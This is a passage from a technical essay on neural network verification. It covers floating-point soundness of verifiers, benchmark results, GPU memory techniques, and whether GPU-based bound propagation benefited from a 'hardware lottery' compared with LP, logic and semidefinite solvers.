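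Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed the problem in the test that depended on precision and in the hardest of the three tests that depended on the order of addition. β-CROWN had the same results on a CPU as on a GPU, and in 32-bit as in 64-bit arithmetic, so going back to CPUs or to higher precision would not fix these failures. Because the networks were built for these tests, the results show that a guarantee is missing, but not that ordinary networks often fail.

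Interval arithmetic would give valid bounds if it followed the deployed program's precision, rounding and order of operations exactly. But this requires knowing that order, and parallel hardware may not use the same one every time. Szász and colleagues prove that adding the numbers in decreasing order, whether of value or of absolute value, can miss the lowest possible output. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that common file formats for networks leave out number types and numerical optimizations. Tools that analyze the program code could take these into account, but they do not scale well to large networks.

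Jia and Rinard suggest changing the network instead. If every weight and activation is a multiple of some fixed step, the exact result of each sum is also a multiple of a known step. The program can then round away any error smaller than half that step. Researchers have done much less work on training and verifying such quantized networks than ordinary ones.

### Testing verifiers against known answers

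False proofs are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to most of the hard benchmark problems. In the annual competition, a false proof is normally discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, therefore includes false properties with counterexamples that standard gradient attacks tend to miss.

The 2026 version has 60 problems. The simple attack in SuperSimple found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and received one penalty, its only one in the regular track. NeuralSAT found 13 and received eight penalties. The penalties don't measure rounding errors alone, because Ladner and colleagues also penalize missing counterexamples, and ordinary bugs can cause false proofs. nnenum, which runs on a CPU, was also penalized, 58 times across the regular track.

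Rounding also causes trouble with counterexamples. Suppose the minimum of f over the region is 0.00005. The property f > 0 is then true, but under a small tolerance the minimizing input could count as a counterexample. Earlier competitions allowed such a tolerance on all constraints, so two contradictory answers could both be correct.

In 2026 the organizers required the input to lie exactly inside the region and recomputed the output with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, on a CPU. A tool still earns full points for a counterexample that misses the output condition by at most 10⁻⁴, but the organizers do not use that counterexample to penalize a tool that reported a proof. Two tools can therefore earn points for contradictory answers. As Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, ONNX Runtime rounds too, so the rule makes borderline decisions reproducible but not exact.

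### A sound solver on the GPU, and checkable proofs

Tsao and Talbot built a solver called JET that rounds outward on the GPU. JET treats every neuron as an unknown with an interval of possible values and every layer as a constraint. It narrows the intervals by working forward from the input and backward from the property. If this does not determine whether the property holds, JET halves the input box and repeats the process on each half.

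The evaluation compared JET with four other verifiers on nine problems from the competition's SAT-ReLU benchmark, which encodes 3-SAT formulas as networks and has known answers. The other tools ran with their gradient attacks turned off, and each problem had a five-minute limit.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | Undecided or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
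| NeuralSAT, CPU and GPU alike | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, CPU with outward rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU and GPU alike | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All the wrong answers were false proofs. The benchmark is unusually sensitive to rounding because a counterexample requires one of the network's outputs to be at most 0, and at a satisfying assignment that output is exactly 0. If rounding raises a lower bound from 0 to 10⁻⁸, the verifier discards a subdomain that contains the counterexample. Most practical properties leave a larger margin.

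PyRAT shows the trade-off most clearly. Its CPU mode rounds outward and made no mistakes, but it finished only one problem, which Tsao and Talbot attribute to the time spent repeatedly switching the processor's rounding mode. Its GPU mode uses PyTorch and gave two false proofs. JET shows that a complete search can be sound on a GPU, but it uses plain intervals and solved only two of the small problems. GPUPoly rounds outward and computes much tighter bounds, but it has no search to make it complete.

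A verifier can also search with fast, inexact arithmetic and have a separate program check the result. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal for the competition is to require a proof for every "property holds" answer. A branch-and-bound proof could list the final subdomains with their slopes α and multipliers β. The checker would confirm that the subdomains cover the whole region and recompute each bound in exact arithmetic.

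Small errors in the multipliers would do little harm, because any permitted values give a valid bound. In the earlier example with one split, β = 0.5 gave the best bound, 0.5. If the GPU returned β = 0.4999999, the exact bound would be 0.4999998, which still proves the property. The checker would not have to choose splits or tune anything, but it would have to check the hidden bounds as well, and exact arithmetic could be slow for a search with hundreds of thousands of subdomains. The proof would also apply only to the network computed in real arithmetic, so the gap that Szász and colleagues describe would remain.

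### Memory

A GPU has much less memory than an equally priced CPU machine. In the 2026 competition, the GPU had 24 GB and the CPU machine had 256 GB. A network's weights rarely fill a GPU. The 138 million parameters of VGG16, an image classifier, take up about 0.55 GB, and α,β-CROWN verified all 18 of the network's properties on the 24 GB card. The coefficient matrices and slopes can take up far more memory, because they grow with the number of neurons, properties and subdomains.

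*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, June 2026) adapted two techniques from the training of large models to auto_LiRPA, and used two GPUs with 48 GB each.

Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the coefficient matrices between the GPUs. On a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, this cut peak memory from 26.8 GB on one GPU to 13.5 GB on each of two. In deeper networks it loosens the bounds, because the program uses interval arithmetic for some hidden neurons. Computing exact CROWN bounds for those neurons would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step. On the smallest of three MNIST networks, the final bounds agreed with those from a single GPU to within 10⁻⁷. On the next, they differed by up to 5.6, and on the deepest by up to 792. The bounds were still valid,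 but a difference of 792 makes them too loose for most proofs.

Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the weights. Each GPU stores half of every weight matrix and assembles the full matrix just before processing that layer. The bounds are identical to the last bit. On wide networks, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%, for example from 16.7 to 10.2 GB for eight layers of 4,096 neurons.

Neither result helps much with branch-and-bound. One MNIST network had 1.5 MB of weights, but its slopes took about 1.5 GB when the verifier processed 4,096 subdomains at once. Dividing the weights increased peak memory from 1,537 to 1,541 MB because of the extra communication. On a large CIFAR-100 network, the weights took about 95 MB and the slopes more than 4 GB.

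Vorobyov and Ilyushin did not verify any network that was too large for one of their GPUs. The network with 262,144 hidden neurons would not fit on a single 24 GB card, but tensor parallelism could make it fit on two. Tensor parallelism helps mainly with wide, shallow networks and with bounds computed without a search. During a search, it is simpler to use a smaller batch. Going from 4,096 subdomains to 512 reduced peak memory from 1,537 to 212 MB, though a smaller batch is slower if it leaves the GPU partly idle. Dividing the slopes or the subdomains among several GPUs would address the larger share of the memory, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin leave both to future work.

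### Many cheap bounds or a few strong deductions

A GPU can bound a thousand subdomains at once, but if every split doubles the number of subdomains, a thousandfold speedup lets the search go only ten splits deeper along each branch. A deduction that fixes ten neurons without splitting them saves the same amount of work. This is why cutting planes from a MIP solver could reduce the search so sharply on the CIFAR-10 networks.

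Results on the nine SAT-ReLU problems partly support this. NeuralSAT, which learns clauses and uses a MIP solver, solved eight, and Marabou, running on a CPU, solved six. The default branch-and-bound in α,β-CROWN solved none. But all six of Marabou's answers were counterexamples, which gradient attacks often find easily, and Marabou did not prove any properties. In the competition, α,β-CROWN combined an attack with a MIP solver and solved all 100 SAT-ReLU problems.

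Batched search can also work on logical puzzles. CORA, which processes zonotopes in batches on a GPU and splits both inputs and neurons, solved all 50 unsatisfiable formulas in the 2026 competition. nnenum, on a CPU with 64 virtual cores, solved only three. Running on a CPU therefore does not guarantee the benefit of strong reasoning, which depends on the method.

On small networks, CPU tools sometimes finish sooner. The 2026 results for ACAS Xu include a group of 20 easy proofs that took nnenum between 0.01 and 1 second each and α,β-CROWN between 0.26 and 1.7 seconds. On harder cases the order reversed:

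| ACAS Xu proof | nnenum, CPU | α,β-CROWN, GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 43 | 61.5 s | 2.3 s |
| Problem 65 | 67.0 s | 12.9 s |
| Problem 73 | 67.9 s | 3.9 s |

So on this benchmark the GPU design takes about a second longer on easy problems and finishes a minute sooner on some hard ones. A CPU isn't always the better choice for a small network, either. One benchmark checks the stability of a drone controller with a network of only 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of its properties, and no other tool proved any.

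Developers have responded to the bias by combining both kinds of method. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright can all call a MIP solver, and Bright passes it selected subdomains.

Many problems remain too hard for this combination. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of networks trained to be verifiable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It left 2,994 undecided, including 14% of the properties for one wide CIFAR-10 network. For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 properties of varying difficulty from this set. α,β-CROWN solved 38, more than any other tool. No tool that relied mainly on a CPU solved nearly as many, though no large team had designed a tool for the competition's CPU machine.

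## Was it a hardware lottery?

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that success in computing needs many things to go right at once. A good idea can therefore look like a failure because one tool is missing, and a weaker idea can win because it suits existing tools. Researchers who take their machines for granted then credit or blame the idea alone.

### Hooker's examples

Charles Babbage designed the analytical engine, a general-purpose computer, in 1837. He never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered its main ideas, such as conditional branching, about a century later, when they had the electronics to try them out.

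Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers invented backpropagation in the 1960s and combined it with convolutional networks in 1989, but deep networks won wide acceptance only decades later. Hooker attributes the delay mostly to CPUs, which are slow at large matrix products because they move data to and from memory through a narrow channel. In the 2000s researchers began to train networks on GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for games and films. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 CPU cores to recognize cats in images, and a year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

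Software can have the same effect. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI research was symbolic, representing knowledge as logical rules. The field's standard languages, LISP and Prolog, suited such rules but were awkward for neural networks. In neural network verification, logic-based methods have lost that advantage and now have the worse tools.

A more recent case is the capsule network, an image classifier that uses some unusual operations besides matrix products. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. Hooker does not claim capsule networks are better, and admits it is hard to know whether any losing idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

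### The cost of switching tools

In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh and colleagues, including Hooker, measured how hard it is to leave a familiar combination of hardware and software. They sampled more than 60 functions from each of three tensor libraries and ran the libraries' own tests for them on a GPU and a TPU. The table gives the share of functions that failed at least some of their tests.

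| Library | Failed on the GPU | Failed on the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Of the 43 PyTorch functions that Mince and colleagues could time on both a GPU and a TPU, 35 took more than ten times as long on the TPU. Sorting took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and almost a second on the TPU, while a convolution took only 1.5 times as long on the TPU. In JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, 92% of the functions ran faster on the TPU.

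The tests were very short, so fixed overheads probably affected the results more than they would in a long computation, and the libraries have changed since then. But the results suggest that a verifier written in PyTorch could not easily have moved away from GPUs. They are weaker evidence about the move from CPUs to GPUs, because Mince and colleagues did not test CPUs. They also measured only how hard it is to switch, and a method that is hard to abandon may still be the best one available.

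### Two conditions

To test Hooker's definition on verifiers, we can split it into two conditions:

1. Bound propagation owes its lead to its fit with existing tools. If every method ran on a CPU, most of the lead should disappear.
2. A losing method would match or beat it with comparable hardware and investment.

The first condition is too weak by itself, because any program that uses its machine well would count as a lottery winner. Hooker finds the second condition hard to check, and the answer may differ between the losing methods, which include LP solvers, logic solvers, semidefinite programming and tighter linear relaxations.

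### Evidence for a lottery

Bound propagation uses GPUs, which chipmakers developed for graphics, and tensor libraries, which technology companies developed to train networks, so verification researchers did not have to pay for either. LP solvers had no similar tools at the time. The first GPU version of PDLP appeared two years after α,β-CROWN first won the competition.

Some researchers also chose their methods to suit the hardware. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) write that the main problems with SMT and MIP solvers are that they can take exponential time and typically cannot run on GPUs or TPUs. They required their own solver to use only simple operations that run well on these chips. This is the kind of selection Hooker describes, in which an idea loses support because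 it does not run on the popular hardware.

Research effort and benchmarks followed. By 2026 most competition entries used a GPU, and the α,β-CROWN team had helped propose several of the benchmarks.

A possible victim of the lottery is A.set, a verifier that uses a tighter relaxation than the triangle. It also runs on GPUs, but Wang and colleagues remark that its extra computation and the difficulty of implementing it efficiently usually cancel out the benefit. Their results on the three CIFAR-10 networks include A.set and β-CROWN with the same splitting rule:

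| Network | A.set: time, branches | β-CROWN: time, branches |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 382 s, 12,005 | 226 s, 509,609 |
| Wide | 166 s, 2,233 | 118 s, 217,691 |
| Deep | 190 s, 2,491 | 6.1 s, 205 |

On Wide, A.set needed about 100 times fewer branches but took 40% longer, with the same share of timeouts. Code 1.5 times as fast would have put it ahead, and it is uncertain which was actually faster, because the times were measured on different groups' machines. On Deep, A.set was 31 times slower and also needed more branches, so better code could hardly have closed the gap.

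### Evidence against a lottery

The first condition fails for single bounds because bound propagation was already much faster than LP solvers when both ran on one CPU core. It only partly holds for complete verification. The GPU contributed some of the speedup there, but the better bounds contributed at least as much on two of the three CIFAR-10 networks.

LP and MIP solvers had also received plenty of investment. In 2017 they were mature commercial products that suited the desktop machines most researchers had. If existing tools decided the outcome, they should have favored the solvers at first. Some of the test problems also came from outside the winning side. Wang and colleagues took the three CIFAR-10 networks and their properties from earlier work by other groups, including the developers of GNN-Online, an LP-based verifier.

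The best evidence on the second condition comes from semidefinite programming, because one verifier based on it used the same kind of hardware and software as β-CROWN.

### A rival on the same hardware

A semidefinite verifier starts from an exact description of the ReLU. The output a = max(0, z) is the only number that satisfies

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a(a − z) ≤ 0.

If a is positive, the third condition gives a ≤ z, so a must equal z. Otherwise a is 0 and z cannot be positive. The triangle relaxation keeps the first two conditions and replaces the third with a linear upper bound on a. A semidefinite relaxation keeps all three but replaces each product of two variables with a new variable. It requires the matrix of these new variables to have no negative eigenvalues, which is true of any matrix of actual products.

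Take the two neurons from earlier, with inputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. The task is to prove that

f = 2.9 − a₁ − a₂

is positive. This is true because a₁ + a₂ never exceeds 2. The triangle constraints allow each output to be as large as z/2 + 1. Adding these gives a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, so the lower bound on f is −0.1 and the proof fails.

Adding the two quadratic conditions instead gives

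a₁² + a₂² ≤ x₁(a₁ + a₂) + x₂(a₁ − a₂).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most 2√(a₁² + a₂²). Hence √(a₁² + a₂²) is at most 2, and a₁ + a₂ is at most 2√2, or about 2.83. The lower bound on f is now 0.07, which proves the property without splitting.

Branch-and-bound with the triangle relaxation also succeeds. It splits the first neuron, finds that the side z₁ ≥ 0 still has a bound of −0.1, and splits the second neuron on that side. After computing five bounds, it reaches the exact minimum, 0.9. The semidefinite method does more work to compute one strong bound, while branch-and-bound computes several weaker ones.

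Standard semidefinite solvers use interior-point methods, whose memory use grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons. Dathathri and colleagues estimate that such a solver would need about 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 neurons. Their solver, SDP-FO, gives each condition a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for splits, and adjusts the multipliers by gradient steps. It then bounds the remaining quadratic function using the smallest eigenvalue of a large matrix. SDP-FO estimates this eigenvalue without constructing the matrix, by repeatedly computing the matrix's product with a vector. Automatic differentiation computes each product with about as much computation as a forward and a backward pass through the network.

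SDP-FO thus had GPUs, a tensor library and automatic differentiation, and its bounds are valid no matter when the optimizer stops. Its core took about 100 lines of JAX, and the team came from DeepMind, Google Brain, Stanford and Berkeley. On an MNIST network with ε = 0.1, SDP-FO proved 87.8% of images robust, compared with 0.4% for a linear program.

A year later, Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with SDP-FO's published results on seven networks. They used one MNIST network at ε = 0.3 and six CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255.

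| Network | SDP-FO, verified | SDP-FO, time per image | β-CROWN, verified | β-CROWN, time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 43.4% | over 20 hours | 70.5% | 21 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 32.8% | over 25 hours | 46.5% | 32 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 46.0% | over 25 hours | 54.0% | 12 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 39.6% | over 25 hours | 44.0% | 5.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 40.0% | over 25 hours | 46.0% | 5.6 s |
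| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 39.6% | over 25 hours | 41.5% | 50 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 47.8% | over 25 hours | 50.5% | 5.9 s |

Wang and colleagues call this a difference of three orders of magnitude, which is probably an overstatement. The SDP-FO times are based on an assumed two to three hours for each of ten labels, although Dathathri and colleagues report that most cases finished before the three-hour maximum. SDP-FO also ran on an older GPU. In a separate comparison on a single label per image, SDP-FO took 178 minutes on average and β-CROWN took 3, a factor of about 60. β-CROWN still gave the better bound for all 100 images on both networks tested. The verified percentages come from different samples of images, so chance could explain the two-point gap on CNN-A-Mix, but not the gaps of 27 and 14 points at the top of the table.

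Without splitting, SDP-FO's bounds are much stronger than CROWN's. On the MNIST network, even bounds with jointly tuned slopes had verified only 14% of the images. β-CROWN overtook SDP-FO by searching, which was feasible because each of its bounds took so little computation.

Benchmark bias cannot easily explain the result either. Dathathri and colleagues had chosen networks that nobody had trained to be verifiable, because linear relaxations did badly on them. So the second condition probably fails for semidefinite programming. The test was imperfect, though, because SDP-FO was a single project, whereas several groups had worked on CROWN and branch-and-bound.

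*SDP-CROWN* (2025) returns to the semidefinite idea in a different form, using it to tighten bound propagation when the allowed change to an image is limited by Euclidean distance rather than pixel by pixel. It handles networks with 65,000 neurons, which are too large for traditional semidefinite solvers.

The second condition remains open for logic solvers because nobody has a GPU version of conflict-driven search that works comparably well. AI coding tools like the one behind Vibecheck may make it easier to write one. The condition is also open for batched LP solvers, because nobody has yet compared them directly with bound propagation.

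### Was the fit an accident?

There is a good argument that luck, which the word "lottery" implies, had little to do with it. Designers build neural networks mostly from matrix products, partly because GPUs compute them quickly. Bound propagation reuses the same matrices, so any chip that is good at training a network should also be good at bounding it. Wang and colleagues' observation that CROWN runs efficiently on TPUs as well as GPUs fits this argument. A general LP solver, by contrast, receives the same weights as one long list of constraints and makes little use of their order.

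This argument explains why bound propagation could use GPUs so easily, but not fully why it succeeded over other methods. SDP-FO also follows the layers of the network and could use the same hardware, yet it was less successful. Branch-and-bound, which made the largest difference to what β-CROWN could prove, does not come from the structure of the network.

The argument also takes neural networks as given, even though they are the leading example of a hardware lottery in Hooker's essay. If deep learning succeeded because of GPUs, then GPUs are also an indirect reason for the success of verifiers that copy its structure. If symbolic AI had stayed dominant, researchers might now be verifying systems of logical rules, probably with logic solvers.

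Whether this counts as a lottery depends on the comparison. For someone who has to verify a neural network today, the fit between network and verifier is a real advantage of bound propagation, whatever the reason neural networks became common. But if computing had developed differently, verification would probably look different too. So the argument weakens the claim that bound propagation was lucky compared with other ways of verifying networks, but implies that the luck was in the success of the networks themselves.

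Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025) present both sides of a similar disagreement about deep learning in *All in on MatMul?*, a post on the blog of SIGARCH, a society for computer architects. One side follows the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argues that the methods that make the best use of growing computing power win in the end. On this view, deep learning won fairly, and shared hardware lets new ideas compete on equal terms. The other side points to a feedback loop in which chips favor certain algorithms, those algorithms become dominant, and companies build still more specialized chips for them. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also observe that researchers now routinely rewrite problems as matrix products to benefit from existing tools, which fairly describes SDP-FO.

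A blog post, *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023), explicitly rejects Hooker's picture. It attributes most of the differences between deep learning and the brain to hardware, because each relies on operations that its hardware does efficiently. If so, it makes little sense to compare algorithms without specifying the hardware. That seems too strong for verifiers, since one can compare bounds by their tightness and by the number of multiplications they take. But it is a useful warning about running times, which always depend on both the algorithm and the machine.

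Verification has its own feedback loop. Researchers train networks so that bound propagation can verify them, and some of these networks become benchmarks. A method that needs networks with different properties then starts at a disadvantage.

### A test outside neural networks

*GEAR*, which Zhou and colleagues published in November 2026, applies GPU bound propagation to general optimization problems. Many of these are engineering problems, such as designing water networks or packing circles, and nobody chose their formulas to suit a GPU. If bound propagation depended entirely on the structure of neural networks, it should do badly on these problems.

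The task is also harder than verification in one respect. A verifier compares its bound with a fixed threshold, whereas an optimizer has to find the best permitted point and prove that no other is better. Take the problem of minimizing x between 0 and 1, subject to x ≥ ½. The answer is ½, but a bound that ignores the constraint stays at 0 for every box that contains 0, however small the box. GEAR adds the constraint with a multiplier λ, in the same way that β-CROWN adds a split. With λ = 1 the function becomes

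x + (½ − x) = ½,

which gives the right bound on the whole interval.

Zhou and colleagues tested GEAR on 505 problems with continuous variables and finite ranges. Each solver had 180 seconds per problem to find a valid solution and prove it optimal to within a relative gap of 10⁻⁴. GEAR solved 421 problems, and Gurobi solved 401, the most of the six established global solvers tested.

| Type of problem | Number | GEAR | Gurobi |
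|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 constraints | 330 | 322 | 298 |
| More than 20 constraints | 175 | 99 | 103 |
| Containing exponentials, logarithms, roots or trigonometric functions | 147 | 131 | 110 |
| More than 1,000 variables | 26 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 505 | 421 | 401 |

The six other solvers together solved 427 problems, including 22 that GEAR did not, while GEAR solved 16 that none of them could.

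All the solvers ran on a workstation with an eight-core CPU, but only GEAR also used its GPU, an RTX 5090. Even so, GEAR was usually slower on problems that both it and the global solvers could solve. It typically took between 4 and 29 seconds, whereas the fastest global solver took a few hundredths of a second. Gurobi had solved more problems than GEAR until about 35 seconds, so a time limit shorter than that would have reversed the result.

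GEAR's bound on each box is looser than that of a linear program. For the product xy with x and y between 1 and 3, the earlier bound xy ≥ x + y − 1 is one of two standard lower bounds. The other is

xy ≥ 3x + 3y − 9.

At (3, 3) the first gives 5 and the second gives 9, the exact value. At (1, 1) the first is exact and the second gives −3. A linear program can use both at once, but bound propagation can use only one. GEAR uses the one with the higher minimum over the box, which here is the first. It relies on bounding many boxes at once to make up for the lost precision.

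However, GEAR solved 293 of the 421 problems without splitting the original box. Zhou and colleagues also examined the 22 problems that GEAR solved but neither Gurobi nor SCIP, a leading open-source solver, did. On twelve, GEAR exploited special structure, for example by substituting x = eʸ to make a problem convex, or by using symmetry. On four, its general bounds were better. On the other six, a competing solver returned a point that broke a constraint by more than the tolerance of 10⁻⁶, in most cases very slightly. A CPU solver could use the same substitutions, so much of GEAR's lead over these two solvers may not depend on the GPU.

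An ablation test supports the same conclusion. A standard verifier pipeline, with bound propagation and a gradient attack, solved none of the 505 problems, mainly because it had no way to keep valid solutions and compare them with its bounds. Adding presolve and several CPU methods brought the total to 219. The GPU search for solutions added 50, bounds that account for the constraints added 97, and better relaxations and splitting added the last 55. As in the experiments on tuning and batching, these contributions depend on the order in which the parts were added.

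Gurobi or SCIP solved 18 problems that GEAR did not, and 16 of these have many constraints with products of variables. GEAR's initial linear relaxation was about as tight as Gurobi's on these problems, but Gurobi searched much faster. It processed between 2,900 and 40,000 subproblems per second by restarting each linear program from the previous solution. GEAR's LP search, which runs on the CPU, processed between 1 and 207 per second, and its looser GPU bounds closed little of the remaining gap. So here the classical solver had the speed advantage that GPU verifiers have on neural networks.

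GEAR is therefore evidence that bound propagation can be useful without the structure of a neural network, at least on small problems with complicated functions. It is weaker evidence about a hardware lottery, because the solvers it was compared with had no GPU. GEAR already uses PDHG, the method behind the new GPU solvers for linear programs, to find some of its multipliers. A closer test of the second condition would run a solver built on linear programs on the same GPU and the same 505 problems.
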